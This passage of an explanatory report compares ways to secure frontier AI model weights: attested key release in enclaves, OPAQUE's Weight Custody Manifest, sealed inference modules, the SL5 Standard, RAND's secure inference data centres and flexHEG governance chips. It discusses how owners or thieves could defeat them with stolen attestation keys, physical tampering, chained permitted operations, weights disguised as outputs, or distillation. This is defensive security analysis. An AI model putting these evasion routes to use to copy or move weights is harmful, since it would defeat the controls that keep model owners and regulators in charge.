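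The parties can confirm that the finished program matches its source by rebuilding it, but only if every stage is repeatable, from compiling the code to packaging the enclave. Otherwise, the rebuilt program may differ from the original even if no one has tampered with it. If the build can't be made repeatable, reviewers can use software that compares the finished program with its source, or adopt a program that a third party has built and checked. The second option depends on the third party's assurances being sound.

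The machine that builds the loader is an attractive target. An intruder could add malicious code to the loader before everyone approves it, and the chip would then correctly attest that the approved program was running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a talk at the 2016 Black Hat security conference showing that developers had downloaded enclave-building tools over an unencrypted web connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools. Third-party components such as code libraries carry a similar risk, and the paper recommends using as few as possible.

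Although review of the code is shared, whoever can change the key service's policy has final control of the weights, and the paper assigns that power to the model owner. It warns that if anyone else controls the key service and only software rules restrain them, the guarantee to the owner fails.

### Threats the 2025 design leaves to others

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host, the network and the stored files. They sort the remaining risks by origin. The team building a system can introduce weaknesses, such as a careless release policy, and can find them through reviews and mock attacks. The system inherits other risks, called "systemic", from the chips, the cloud provider's software or the cryptography it relies on.

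The paper's list of systemic risks includes physical attacks, side-channel leaks, tampering with hardware before delivery, and theft of a private key that signs attestations. The paper states that some systemic risks may be out of scope but does not specify which. It recommends watching for newly disclosed flaws and installing patches promptly. For SL5, it repeats RAND's recommendation of an expert team that searches for undiscovered flaws. Patches help with faulty software but may not repair a weakness in an installed chip.

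### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as an open standard, released as a developer preview with a Python software kit and a public test suite. It is for model builders whose customers insist on running the model on infrastructure under their own control, such as a cloud that stays within one country's borders. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, says the standard "protects the model from the customer". The builder and customer have much the same relationship as the custodian and borrower in AIGovTool.

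The builder approves in advance the conditions a machine must meet. The 2025 paper offers design principles and a reference design, and the Manifest adds a written specification and code that other companies can adopt and test.

The exchange follows the usual steps of attested key release. The attestation ties the challenge, the program's measurement and the transport key to one launch of the workload, so an attacker cannot combine a good measurement from one launch with a transport key from another. The exchange always includes evidence from the processor, but it includes evidence from the GPU only "where required". If a builder's conditions do not require GPU evidence, the decryption key may go to a machine whose GPU has not been attested.

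Builders can also withdraw access later if the conditions change, but to stop a model already running, they would need something like AIGovTool's check before each request, or repeated attestation.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, the kind of comparison that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. Both results are self-reported. The run on a single H100 also did not test the links between accelerators that a frontier model would need.

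The public demonstration proves much less. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, so no hardware separates the broker, which holds the key, from the workload that requests it. The key is a placeholder, and the attestation evidence is synthetic rather than signed by a chip.

The test suite has 91 cases across four levels (32, 37, 12 and 10, from first to fourth), and all of them pass. The tests use synthetic certificate roots in place of the manufacturers' real ones and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. They can check whether the code applies the protocol's rules to the evidence it receives, but they would not detect a broker that accepts a forged GPU report or a server whose protections do not work. Help Net Security notes that checking the hardware requires a separate test on the machine where the builder plans to run the model.

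### Physical attacks and the replies to them

The main objection to all these designs is that researchers with physical access to machines have recovered secrets that attestation relies on. An attacker with a stolen signing key could sign a statement that an approved program is running when it is not. The signature would be valid and the statement fresh, so the broker would release the decryption key.

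Even if a developer keeps its own servers in a guarded building, an attacker might be able to obtain the decryption key with an attestation key stolen from a chip elsewhere, if the developer's broker accepts any genuine chip of the right type. The individual GPU identities that OpenAI asked for would reduce this risk, because the attacker would need the key of a chip on the developer's approved list. Revoking a stolen key's certificate also helps, but only after someone notices the theft.

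In its publications, the industry has mostly responded to physical attacks by defining what its protections cover. The Confidential Computing Consortium, for example, excludes long, invasive attacks on a chip. NVIDIA says its reference design does not protect against application flaws, operators who shut workloads down, or insecure networks and storage, and does not apply to software-only isolation. It lists physical attacks neither among these exclusions nor among the threats the design protects against. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute had already conceded that hardware attacks needed attention before anyone relied on its demonstration.

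Whether it is reasonable to leave physical attacks out of scope depends on who has the machine. In a large cloud data centre, an intruder who breaks in over the network, or an administrator working from a desk, cannot take a server apart, so protecting against only such people still covers many realistic thefts. AIGovTool and the Weight Custody Manifest are meant for models on the customer's own infrastructure, where a dishonest customer could have undisturbed access to a server for months. Leaving physical attacks out of scope there leaves out the customer, whom the scheme is supposed to restrain.

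OPAQUE points to the published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature does not show whether it came from an authorised key or one that an attacker has already extracted. The other designs have the same limit because in each of them a remote party judges a machine by what its chip has signed. An owner can make a stolen key harder to use by restricting releases to named devices, keeping the key service offline most of the time and checking its logs for unexpected requests, but the key's signatures will still look genuine. Meeting RAND's first condition, a TEE that withstands physical attack, depends on how the hardware is built and how well the building around it is secured.

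## Purpose-built inference modules and data centres

An attacker backed by a state may have the money and laboratories to open up a chip, and commercial confidential computing largely leaves this kind of attack out of scope. In 2026, three groups published plans for withstanding such attackers. All three plans aim at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, and are still designs. Researchers from Irregular, RAND and several other organisations proposed a sealed device that stores a model's weights and runs the model inside. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers, data centre operators and government specialists, drafted requirements for a developer's whole site. RAND designed a data centre that only runs inference.

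### The secure weight module

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, propose a secure weight module (SWM), a device that stores the weights and does all computation on them within one tamper-resistant boundary. RAND had suggested such a device in 2024 by analogy with hardware security modules (HSMs), but left open how it would work. The 2026 proposal centres on an accelerator that can only run inference on transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. The complete module would have these parts:

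- A write-once store holds the weights.
- A separate working memory holds prompts, intermediate results and answers.
- Fixed data paths connect the two memories and prevent weight data from leaking into the working memory.
- The accelerator accepts only the few instructions that inference needs, with no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights.
- An independent monitor checks continuously that the chip is carrying out only valid operations, and raises a fault if it is not.
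- A hardened enclosure detects intrusion, and the device then erases its secrets.

Some of the proposed protections address subtler leaks. Parts of the chip would use its shared data channel at separate times, so that one part could not use timing to learn about another. The hardware would also check memory references and enforce the permitted order of instructions.

The owner would check the module's attestation before loading the weights, much as a key broker checks a server before releasing a key. The weights would then stay inside the module. Its circuits would control what data could leave, and no software change could override them, whereas a TEE relies on approved software for this.

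Gekker and colleagues leave several practical questions open. If the store can be written only once, every new version of a model needs new modules. If owners can erase and reload it, attackers will target the reloading procedure. The largest models also need several accelerators, and the proposal does not describe how modules would exchange data. It also does not specify who would generate, hold and replace the keys. With TEEs, the hardware vendor does this by default, but Gekker and colleagues think the module may need a different arrangement, particularly because they also suggest using it for international verification.

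### The case for a simpler device

According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced TEE deployments depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. A purpose-built inference module would have no operating system, drivers or hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines). An attacker could interact with it only through a small set of operations built into the hardware.

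A simpler device might also be easier to verify formally. For the module, this would mean proving mathematically that no sequence of permitted operations can send weight data to the output. Gekker and colleagues think such proofs are probably impractical for ordinary processors, which have billions of transistors and complex internal designs. They call a dedicated inference chip with few instructions "a potentially more tractable target".

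The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction about a chip that nobody has yet designed in detail. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the module would need effectively a full GPU inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, whereas existing HSMs contain relatively simple circuits. They also want owners to be able to install patches and new firmware, the low-level software stored on the device. The module therefore could not consist entirely of unchangeable circuits, and its update mechanism would give attackers another way to attack it. A proof also covers only what engineers include in their mathematical description. Even if it showed that the chip's logic never outputs a weight, the chip's power use could still reveal some of the weights, or a factory could build something other than the verified design.

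The module must also be fast enough to use. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent, but they report no measurements. They expect that meeting this target will depend more on the accelerator's design than on the security features.

### What the expert ranking measured

*AI Security Priorities* draws on more than 20 experts. Five of the 30 people invited to early interviews took part, 14 attended a workshop where they rated the importance of possible projects, and seven others estimated how much effort each project would take. Based on the workshop ratings alone, confidential computing ranked fourth for importance out of 68 projects, and the secure weight module ranked eighth.

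The experts rated a one-line proposal to develop a high-end, tamper-proof enclave for storing and using weights. Individual specialists later wrote the detailed sections from their own knowledge. The ranking therefore shows that the group thought such a device important, but not that they endorsed the write-once store, the monitor or any other part of the design.

The scoring method also makes the ranking sensitive to single marks. Participants gave marks from 1 to 5, which Gekker and colleagues converted to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a five counted ten times as much as a four. The module averaged 35.54 and confidential computing 42.73. The marks can be worked out from the published averages and standard deviations. Confidential computing received four fives and seven fours, and the module received four fives, six fours, two threes and a two. The totals differ because participants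 could skip projects. If one person had given the module a five instead of a four, its average would have risen to 42.46 and it would have come fifth.

Both projects scored low on cost-effectiveness, which Gekker and colleagues calculated by dividing importance by the effort required and by the number of existing efforts plus one. The module received 0.03 and confidential computing 0.02, compared with 2.29 for a public collection of security guidance. Confidential computing's score is low partly because many organisations already work on it.

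The estimate of 18 months to 4 years applies only to tamper resistance against state attackers. Gekker and colleagues attribute it to "leading firms" and cite Sommerhalder's *Hardware Security Module* (2023), a chapter in a collection on data protection technologies. The chapter covers the functions, vendors and certification of HSMs, but its text gives no development time, so the basis for the estimate is unclear. Counted from July 2026, development would finish between early 2028 and mid-2030. Gekker and colleagues judge that the complete module, which also needs the new accelerator and a safe interface, is "likely several years away from production readiness".

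Three of the 12 authors, Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, work for Irregular, which Lahav and Nevo co-founded and hold shares in. According to the disclosure statement, Irregular could profit from several recommendations, including those on attack exercises, audits, security standards and public-private investment. A fourth author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could benefit from the recommendations on agents. The statement does not list the module among the recommendations that would benefit either company. However, Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop that produced the rankings. RAND gave the disclosure to independent peer reviewers and asked them to check whether the method or the recommendations favoured the companies.

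The proposal is also not independent of RAND's earlier work. Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 report, and Lahav, who co-wrote it, both helped write the proposal. Its source for the module's use in multilateral verification is Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), an essay on protecting American AI from state attackers.

### The SL5 Standard and its accelerators

The module would protect weights only during inference, but developers also need access to the weights to train models, adjust them and study how they work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers these tasks as well. The preliminary draft, from March 2026, adds requirements to the security catalogue that NIST, the American standards institute, publishes for government systems. It is limited to measures that take years to prepare, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware.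 The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to do so.

Thiergart and colleagues mainly intend their proposal for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them, so they can require a network with no connection to the outside world. Within this network, the machines that handle weights sit in "Weight Enclaves", which here means closed-off sections of the network, each inside one building, rather than TEEs on a chip.

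Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Research experiments carried out by AI models run elsewhere on the isolated network. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop anyone copying the weights out even if the other defences fail. For larger transfers between enclaves, people must carry encrypted storage devices from one building to another. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this could make it impossible to train a model across several sites, and list the security of long-distance links as an open question.

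The buildings follow American rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. These rules call for interlocking doors, alarms and shielding against radio emissions. Where secret material is stored in the open, guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues do not rely on the building alone. They want accelerators to protect the weights even if an intruder controls the host computer, taps the cables or attacks the chip itself. This leads to five requirements:

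- A root of trust in the accelerator gives it an identity, stores its keys and supports attestation.
- The accelerator controls its own memory and can refuse the host access, whatever software the host runs.
- Accelerators encrypt the data they send to one another.
- The computing cores and the memory that hold unencrypted data are protected against tampering.
- The accelerator verifies that it runs only authorised code.

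Data would arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator would decrypt it. The accelerator would then encrypt its results before the host could access them. Accelerators would also authenticate one another without relying on the host. Of the arrangements that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described in 2025, this most resembles the one with a TEE on the accelerator only.

Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues cite NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, which depend on a TEE in the main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, so a flaw in the processor could undermine the accelerator's protection. Chip makers also do not promise the tamper protection that SL5 would need.

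Another gap is what Thiergart and colleagues call composition attacks, in which an attacker combines operations that are each allowed. For example, one operation might copy part of the weights into a working area, and another might send the contents of that area to the host. Checking each operation separately would not detect the attack. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that attests to the sequence of tasks and does not rely on the main processor. The alternative is to merge many steps into a few larger programs and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. Developers could do this without waiting for chip makers, but it might make their software harder to build.

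Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach chip makers while new chips are still at the architecture stage, because adding security features takes years. A developer that waits until it needs SL5 will have to use whatever chips are on the market.

Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI among their contributors, but note that this does not imply endorsement. They also thank Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina, who also worked on *AI Security Priorities*, so agreement between the two documents is not independent confirmation. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk by Thiergart on the standard at a July workshop on AI data centre security, but this does not mean NIST has adopted it. According to an undated profile of one co-author on the website of MATS, a research training programme, the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with AI developers.

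### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a narrower facility that runs finished models but does not train them. RAND calls it a secure inference data centre (SIDC) and intends it to protect the weights, algorithms and data users send in. The design has three main elements.

Partitions divide the system so that an intruder who controls one part does not automatically reach the others. The partitions are connected by data diodes, which are links that can physically carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a transmitter and no receiver. Attackers therefore cannot reverse them by changing software. Verified protocols govern what may pass between partitions, and engineers use formal methods to prove that these protocols have the intended properties.

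Diodes cannot protect the weights without such rules. A model has to send out answers, so some link must lead outwards, and even a one-way link could also carry stolen weights. The diode prevents an attacker from using that link to send commands in, but the protocol has to ensure that only answers come out.

RAND proposes that engineers leave out every feature the facility does not need, from the overall concept down to the circuits. The secure weight module follows similar reasoning on a smaller scale. Such a facility would be inconvenient to use, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not as a replacement for ordinary data centres.

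### Whether existing technology is enough

RAND states that SIDCs "can be implemented today using proven technologies", whereas Gekker and colleagues think a finished module is several years off. The timelines differ partly because the two designs have to protect different things.

| | Secure weight module | SL5 Standard | RAND's SIDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected boundary | One device | A developer's isolated network and buildings | One data centre |
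| Permitted work | Inference, possibly a few other functions | Training, inference and research | Inference |
| Main barrier to weights leaving | Fixed circuits and a tamper-resistant enclosure | Isolated network, limits on outgoing data, secured accelerators | Partitions, one-way links, verified protocols |
| Timing given | Several years to production | 2028 or 2029 | Possible today |

Guards and alarms reduce how much a device has to withstand. An intruder in a building with a five-minute alarm response has little time to open a chip and study it. A dishonest customer with a module on its own premises would have no time limit, so the module must detect the attack by itself and erase its secrets before the customer can extract them. A building can therefore use existing construction methods, but a module depends on tamper resistance that still needs development.

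A guarded building gives less protection against its own staff, or against hardware that someone altered before delivery. Partitions and one-way links could limit where a compromised chip can send data. A guarded building also cannot serve customers who insist on running the model on their own premises, the case that AIGovTool and the Weight Custody Manifest address, but a module could be shipped to them.

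RAND's claim seems reasonable if "today" is read as the date on which work could begin, since the building blocks exist. Data diodes are established products, and engineers already use formal methods on small, critical systems. But a data centre built with them would still be unproven. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, and its high-assurance components would have to be purpose-built and verified. The SL5 Task Force plans for 2028 or 2029 because construction and hardware procurement take years.

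In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible for models that interact with the internet. The 2026 design gives up most of that connectivity and the freedom to change software. However, it departs from the 2024 benchmark, which expected all production use at SL5 to run on HSM-like devices.

The approaches can also be combined. Modules inside a guarded building would face fewer attackers, who would have less time. Thiergart and colleagues already ask for tamper-protected accelerators inside secured rooms. A developer could start with the guarded building and install stronger devices as they became available.

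### Copying a model through its answers

Sealed devices, guarded buildings and key brokers cannot prevent distillation, in which an attacker trains another model on the answers the original gives its users. The attacker never needs the original weights, and the copy has its own unencrypted weights, which run on any suitable chip.

A model's answers are useful because they reflect what it learned, which also makes them useful for training a copy. Hardware security modules (HSMs) are less exposed to this problem. An HSM can sign millions of messages without revealing its key, and decades of cryptography research support that guarantee. Gekker and colleagues point out that no equivalent body of work exists for AI inference.

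Limits on outgoing data do little to stop an attacker from using any answers it receives as training data. The limit in RAND's SL4 benchmark, 50 GB a year for a 1 TB model, still allows about 12 billion tokens of answers a year, at roughly four bytes per token.

Gekker and colleagues list several ways to make a model's answers less useful to someone trying to copy it. A model generates text by calculating a probability for every token that could come next. The module could return only the few most likely tokens and withhold the full list, from which a copier could learn much more about the model. It could also hide the model's intermediate reasoning, or add noise calibrated mathematically to limit how much an output reveals. The operator could watch for patterns of questions that suggest an attempt at copying.

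Hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers harder for honest users to check, and adding noise can make the answers worse. An attacker may also spread questions over many accounts so that none looks suspicious. Gekker and colleagues do not claim that these measures would be enough, even together. They list an extraction-resistant interface as a research project that may require changes to the models themselves, and they describe distillation as an open problem for many uses of AI. They say it must be solved to get the full benefit of the module.

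Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that a developer must protect, because attackers could use them for distillation or to work out how the model was built. They protect outputs mainly by restricting who can query the model. If it runs on a network without outside connections, an attacker would first have to get in or recruit someone with access. This suits a company that keeps its best model for its own research. But if a company sells outputs to the public, a customer who buys enough of them may be able to train a copy of the model, however well the weights are protected.

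## Governance chips that enforce encryption on their own operators

A developer that protects its model with confidential computing can later abandon that protection, because it controls the key broker's policy and can keep an unencrypted copy of the weights. In governance designs, the hardware blocks the export of unencrypted weights, or their use outside agreed rules, even if the owner of the chips wants it. These designs must therefore withstand attacks by the owner as well as by thieves.

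Attested key release cannot by itself force a chip's owner to keep weights encrypted. A TEE makes it harder to falsify a record of past work, but the owner can run other software with no rules built in, as Petrie and Aarne point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). A binding rule about weights therefore requires control over every route by which data can leave an accelerator.

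Petrie and Aarne also note that escaping a licensing rule might require modifying thousands or millions of accelerators, whereas stealing data might require modifying only one. An encryption rule restrains the owner, but it is as easy to defeat as a defence against theft, because the owner has to open only one chip or the small group of chips that together hold the model.

The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a programmable, tamper-protected unit that checks and can block an accelerator's work.

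### How the weight rule changed

The proposal began with a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024). Its August 2024 version lists seven things that regulators could do if every high-performance accelerator had a flexHEG unit. One is to require encryption that makes weights usable only on other flexHEG devices, or only on particular ones, optionally under set rules. The memo specifies that the technology must be impossible to bypass without ruining the chip, and must let decision-makers change the rules without changing the hardware.

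The interim report that followed on 23 August, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), describes a rule for exporting model weights from a chip. Once a model's training has used more than a set amount of computing, its weights may leave the chip only if they are encrypted so that only other flexHEG chips can decrypt them. In one version, any flexHEG chip can decrypt the weights, so anyone with such a chip can run the model, but nobody can modify it without approval or remove its safeguards. In the version that Petrie and colleagues expected to be more common, a company chooses which of its partners' or customers' chips can decrypt the weights. The hardware could also withhold the weights until another party, such as a regulator that has received safety test results, signs a confirmation.

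In 2025 enforcement became optional. The British research agency ARIA, which had employed two of the four authors in 2024, commissioned a three-part study. Its first part, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describes several ways to configure the same hardware:

- With verification only, the chips log where they have sent the weights. The owner can use the logs to prove that the weights have never left a named set of devices. An owner who exports an unencrypted copy can do so, but can no longer give that proof.
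- With a binding commitment, the owner accepts a rule for a fixed period and cannot remove it early.
- With an enforced ruleset, models trained with more than a set amount of computing can never go to a device without flexHEG.

The 2025 study also gave up some of the privacy that the memo promised. The memo argued that checks on the chip would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues considered occasional inspections a practical necessity for early versions, because there would be no good reason to trust the devices to be almost flawless before they were widely used. Inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

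*Technical Options*, the second part of the study, describes the hardware and protocols that an export rule for weights could use, but it contains no such rule.

### A processor on the data path

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that monitors an accelerator, checks its work against the rules and signs statements about the result. Petrie and Aarne want its design to be public, so that outsiders can examine it and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The processor needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers and enough computing power to repeat a sample of the accelerator's arithmetic. They suggest aiming for the computing power of one of the 192 main computing blocks on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip.

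A device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when at least two agree. One manufacturer's backdoor would then not be enough to defeat the check, although a compromised processor might still disrupt the chip's work.

A processor that only receives reports from the accelerator depends on those reports being true. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose an "interlock", a component on the only path for data and instructions into the accelerator. Because the interlock checks what goes in and out, its designers need to know and trust less about the accelerator's internals. The interlock can encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure, and the guarantee processor selects the keys and so controls who can read the data.

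The computing power this encryption needs depends on where the interlock sits. An NVIDIA H100 exchanges about 3 TB per second with its own memory, 900 GB per second with neighbouring accelerators over NVLink, and 128 GB per second over the slower connection to the rest of the system. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting this traffic would take the equivalent of about 11 percent of the chip's computing power for memory, 3 percent for NVLink and 0.5 percent for the slower connection. These are rough calculations rather than measurements, and dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently.

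Petrie and Aarne think outside engineers would do best to start with the network interface controller (NIC), the card that connects a server to the data-centre network. Data-centre operators can already replace this card, and Amazon uses its own cards as a security boundary. However, weights may still be able to leave by another route. In the NVL72 racks they describe, the cards beside the accelerators serve the network that links racks for joint computation, while a separate network carries saved copies of the weights to storage. Enforcing an export rule on weights would require an interlock on the storage network too, or some other way to stop the host computer from reading the accelerator's memory.

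### An enclosure that its owner must not open

The weights are readable inside the accelerator, so a sealed enclosure surrounds the accelerator and the guarantee processor. An enclosure that shows whether someone has opened it may be enough for verifying past behaviour. To enforce an encryption rule, the device must detect the attack and erase its secrets before the owner can copy the weights, because an inspector who later finds a broken seal cannot recall the copies.

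One type of enclosure has a fine conductor running through its walls. Cutting the conductor changes its resistance or capacitance, which the device measures continuously. Other sensors respond to lasers, radiation, unusual temperatures and disturbances in the supply voltage, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. If the device detects tampering, it could erase its keys and data. It could also destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it, permanently closing thousands of switches called antifuses, or igniting a heat-producing material on the chip. Destroying the chip prevents the owner from using it without the rules it enforces, but protecting the weights requires erasing the keys and data quickly.

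Manufacturers have sealed small cryptographic devices against tampering for decades. Petrie and Aarne count four products with the highest rating under the US standard FIPS 140, made by IBM and Private Machines. They know of no publicly reported breaks of these products, although an older IBM model has been broken. AI accelerators are harder to seal because they produce far more heat, up to 1,200 watts for an NVIDIA B200, and the cooling system has to remove that heat without giving an attacker a way in.

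In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, though they found the cost per device difficult to estimate. They argue that the system only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors, and that inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services would add to the risk of getting caught. They expect a company that wants to evade domestic rules to involve only a few trusted employees and a few devices, although Volkswagen's emissions fraud, one of their examples, involved dozens of employees.

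This reply is more convincing for limits on training than for an encryption rule. To exceed a training limit, an owner has to tamper with many chips and keep the tampering secret for as long as they run. Extracting the weights takes only one successful attack, after which the copy can run on ordinary chips indefinitely, so it could be worth spending a great deal to open a single device. The interim report recognises this difference, stating that a high cost per device is enough against some threats but that for others it would be better to prevent even one extraction.

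### Forming an encrypted cluster

Large models run on many accelerators, so flexHEG devices must be able to recognise one another and exchange encrypted data. Petrie and Aarne propose the following protocol:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which, identifying each by a unique number.
2. Each guarantee processor works out from this plan where its own accelerator will send data.
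3. It obtains the recipients' public keys. It can look them up in a table on the device, or it can ask an outside authority, which must approve the connections and may limit their bandwidth or duration.
4. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key, check the sender's approval if the rules require it, and load the key into the circuits that decrypt incoming data.

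A table on the device lets operators connect their chips without asking anyone, whereas an outside authority must approve every cluster and learns how they have arranged their chips.

Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI work often involves sending the same data to many chips. An attacker who compromises one device can therefore read any data stream that the device holds keys for, including data sent to other recipients, and can forge messages from the same senders. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their private keys. This would limit forgery but would not stop the attacker from reading the data.

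### One weight file from training to inference

The cluster protocol protects data moving between running devices, but a finished model also has to pass through storage. The sequence below combines the protocol with the interim report's export rule and adds a sealed data key like those key brokers use. It assumes the rule applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

1. During training, pieces of the weights move between accelerators under session keys. Each interlock attaches a log of the operations that may have contributed to the data. Even with a million accelerators, the log takes up only about 30 MB.
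2. The total passes 10²⁶, and from then on the guarantee processors block unencrypted export.
3. The developer asks to move the model to an inference cluster. The guarantee processors check any conditions, such as a signed confirmation that a regulator has received the test results.
4. They encrypt the weights under a new data key, seal that key to the approved inference devices, and sign a certificate stating how much computing went into the model.
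5. The developer copies the encrypted file to the other site over ordinary networks. Its own staff cannot decrypt the file on the way.
6. The guarantee processors at the inference cluster open the data key, check the certificate, and confirm that the required safeguards are running. They then load the weights into the accelerators.
7. Users receive answers, but the weights cannot leave again unless they are encrypted for another approved device.

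With an ordinary key broker, the model's developer can release the key to any machine it chooses. With a governance chip, the developer never has the data key, so changing its own release policy would not give it a readable copy of the weights.

The export rule works only if the interlock can distinguish an answer from a piece of the weights. Both are data, and an owner could program the accelerator to send out weights disguised as answers. Petrie and colleagues accept that any system has to release some output, and they consider limiting it to small amounts of data. Petrie and Aarne describe a more thorough check, in which the developer's software declares each operation as it happens and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample to verify the declarations. The record of declared operations could show which blocks of memory contain weights. They call this method the most significant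 breakthrough among their options for checking rules, but say it needs considerable research.

An owner could also try to keep the recorded computing total below the threshold, for example by stopping training early, exporting the unencrypted weights while that is still allowed, and feeding them back in as if they were training data. Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor to vouch for large amounts of outside data or a waiting period before anyone could use it. With a three-month wait and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ this way would take at least 30 months.

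Owners could also combine several models that had each stayed below the threshold. Petrie and colleagues think this is unlikely to help more than using about ten times as much computing would, so they suggest setting the threshold low enough to account for this.

### Built in or added later

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of giving accelerators these functions.

| Version | Time needed | Advantage | Weakness for an encryption rule |
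|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated into the chip or its circuit board | 1 to 4 years to reach all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older chips | Best access to data; hardest to separate from the accelerator | Depends on chip makers and cannot reach chips already sold |
| Retrofitted, for example as a network card | 2 to 4 years if integration is straightforward | Other companies can build it for existing accelerators | An owner may be able to detach it |
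| New firmware for existing components | Faster than new hardware | Needs no new parts | Relies on existing hardware security, which physical attacks can defeat |
| Software in a TEE | Fastest for outside developers | Useful for developing and testing the checks | Can report what ran but cannot stop the owner from running something else |

For the integrated version, the two periods total 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, flexHEG chips would not have displaced older ones in frontier AI development until between the start of 2029 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027 so that the chips would be used in the data centres companies were then planning. Only the versions that could be ready sooner could come close to that date.

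If the guarantee processor is retrofitted, someone could intercept accelerators before it is installed and use them without any rules. The interim report suggests pairing the two parts cryptographically so that the accelerator works only with its own guarantee processor, but this requires changing the accelerator, which retrofitting is meant to avoid.

### Rules for chips rather than weights

FlexHEG builds on older proposals that restrict chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers used the term "operating licence" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues from the same month, calls a similar idea "offline licensing". Aarne also co-wrote the flexHEG reports.

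In Petrie and colleagues' version, a chip needs a signed permit to carry out certain work, or to run at all. The permit expires, and an authority can shut the chip down by not renewing the permit. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner could block any shutdown signal. The permit sets no conditions on how the owner stores or exports weights.

The RAND paper also proposed a "fixed set" of chips. In the interim report's adaptation, chips exchange data at high speed only within an agreed cluster and communicate very slowly with everything else. This limits how many accelerators can work on one model, but it does not require encrypted weights. The speed limit on outside communication might apply to the average over several days, so that owners can load and unload data quickly at the start and end of a job. A finished weight file could then leave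 the cluster unencrypted. Petrie and colleagues mention encryption here only in a possible exemption from the speed limit, for backups that can be decrypted only inside the same cluster.

The flexHEG study cites a second CNAS report, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri (December 2024), to support the claim that governments can create demand for secure hardware. The study does not attribute any rule about weights to that report.

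*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes flexHEG as conceptual and recommends pursuing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel, partly to reduce risks sooner. These simpler mechanisms could limit who trains large models but would do little about models already trained and copied. FlexHEG could combine both kinds of rule, since its guarantee processor could also check licences and cluster sizes.

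### Abuse by whoever sets the rules

The people who control the rules could use them for surveillance or to shut down a rival's computers. In response, the interim report says that the units would go into data-centre accelerators, not personal devices, and would send nothing out without the owner's permission and review. It adds that a government determined to control AI computing could already order cloud providers to monitor their customers. That is true, but enforcement built into every chip would take much less effort. The 2025 study acknowledges that rule-setters could "very cheaply exert great power over the uses of the devices".

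Much of this power comes from updates. A device might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working. Whoever signs that firmware could change the device's rules, including any that determine which chips may decrypt a model. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that devices accept an update only if enough members of a named group have signed it, with more signatures required for major changes. If the members were states, no government could impose a rule alone.

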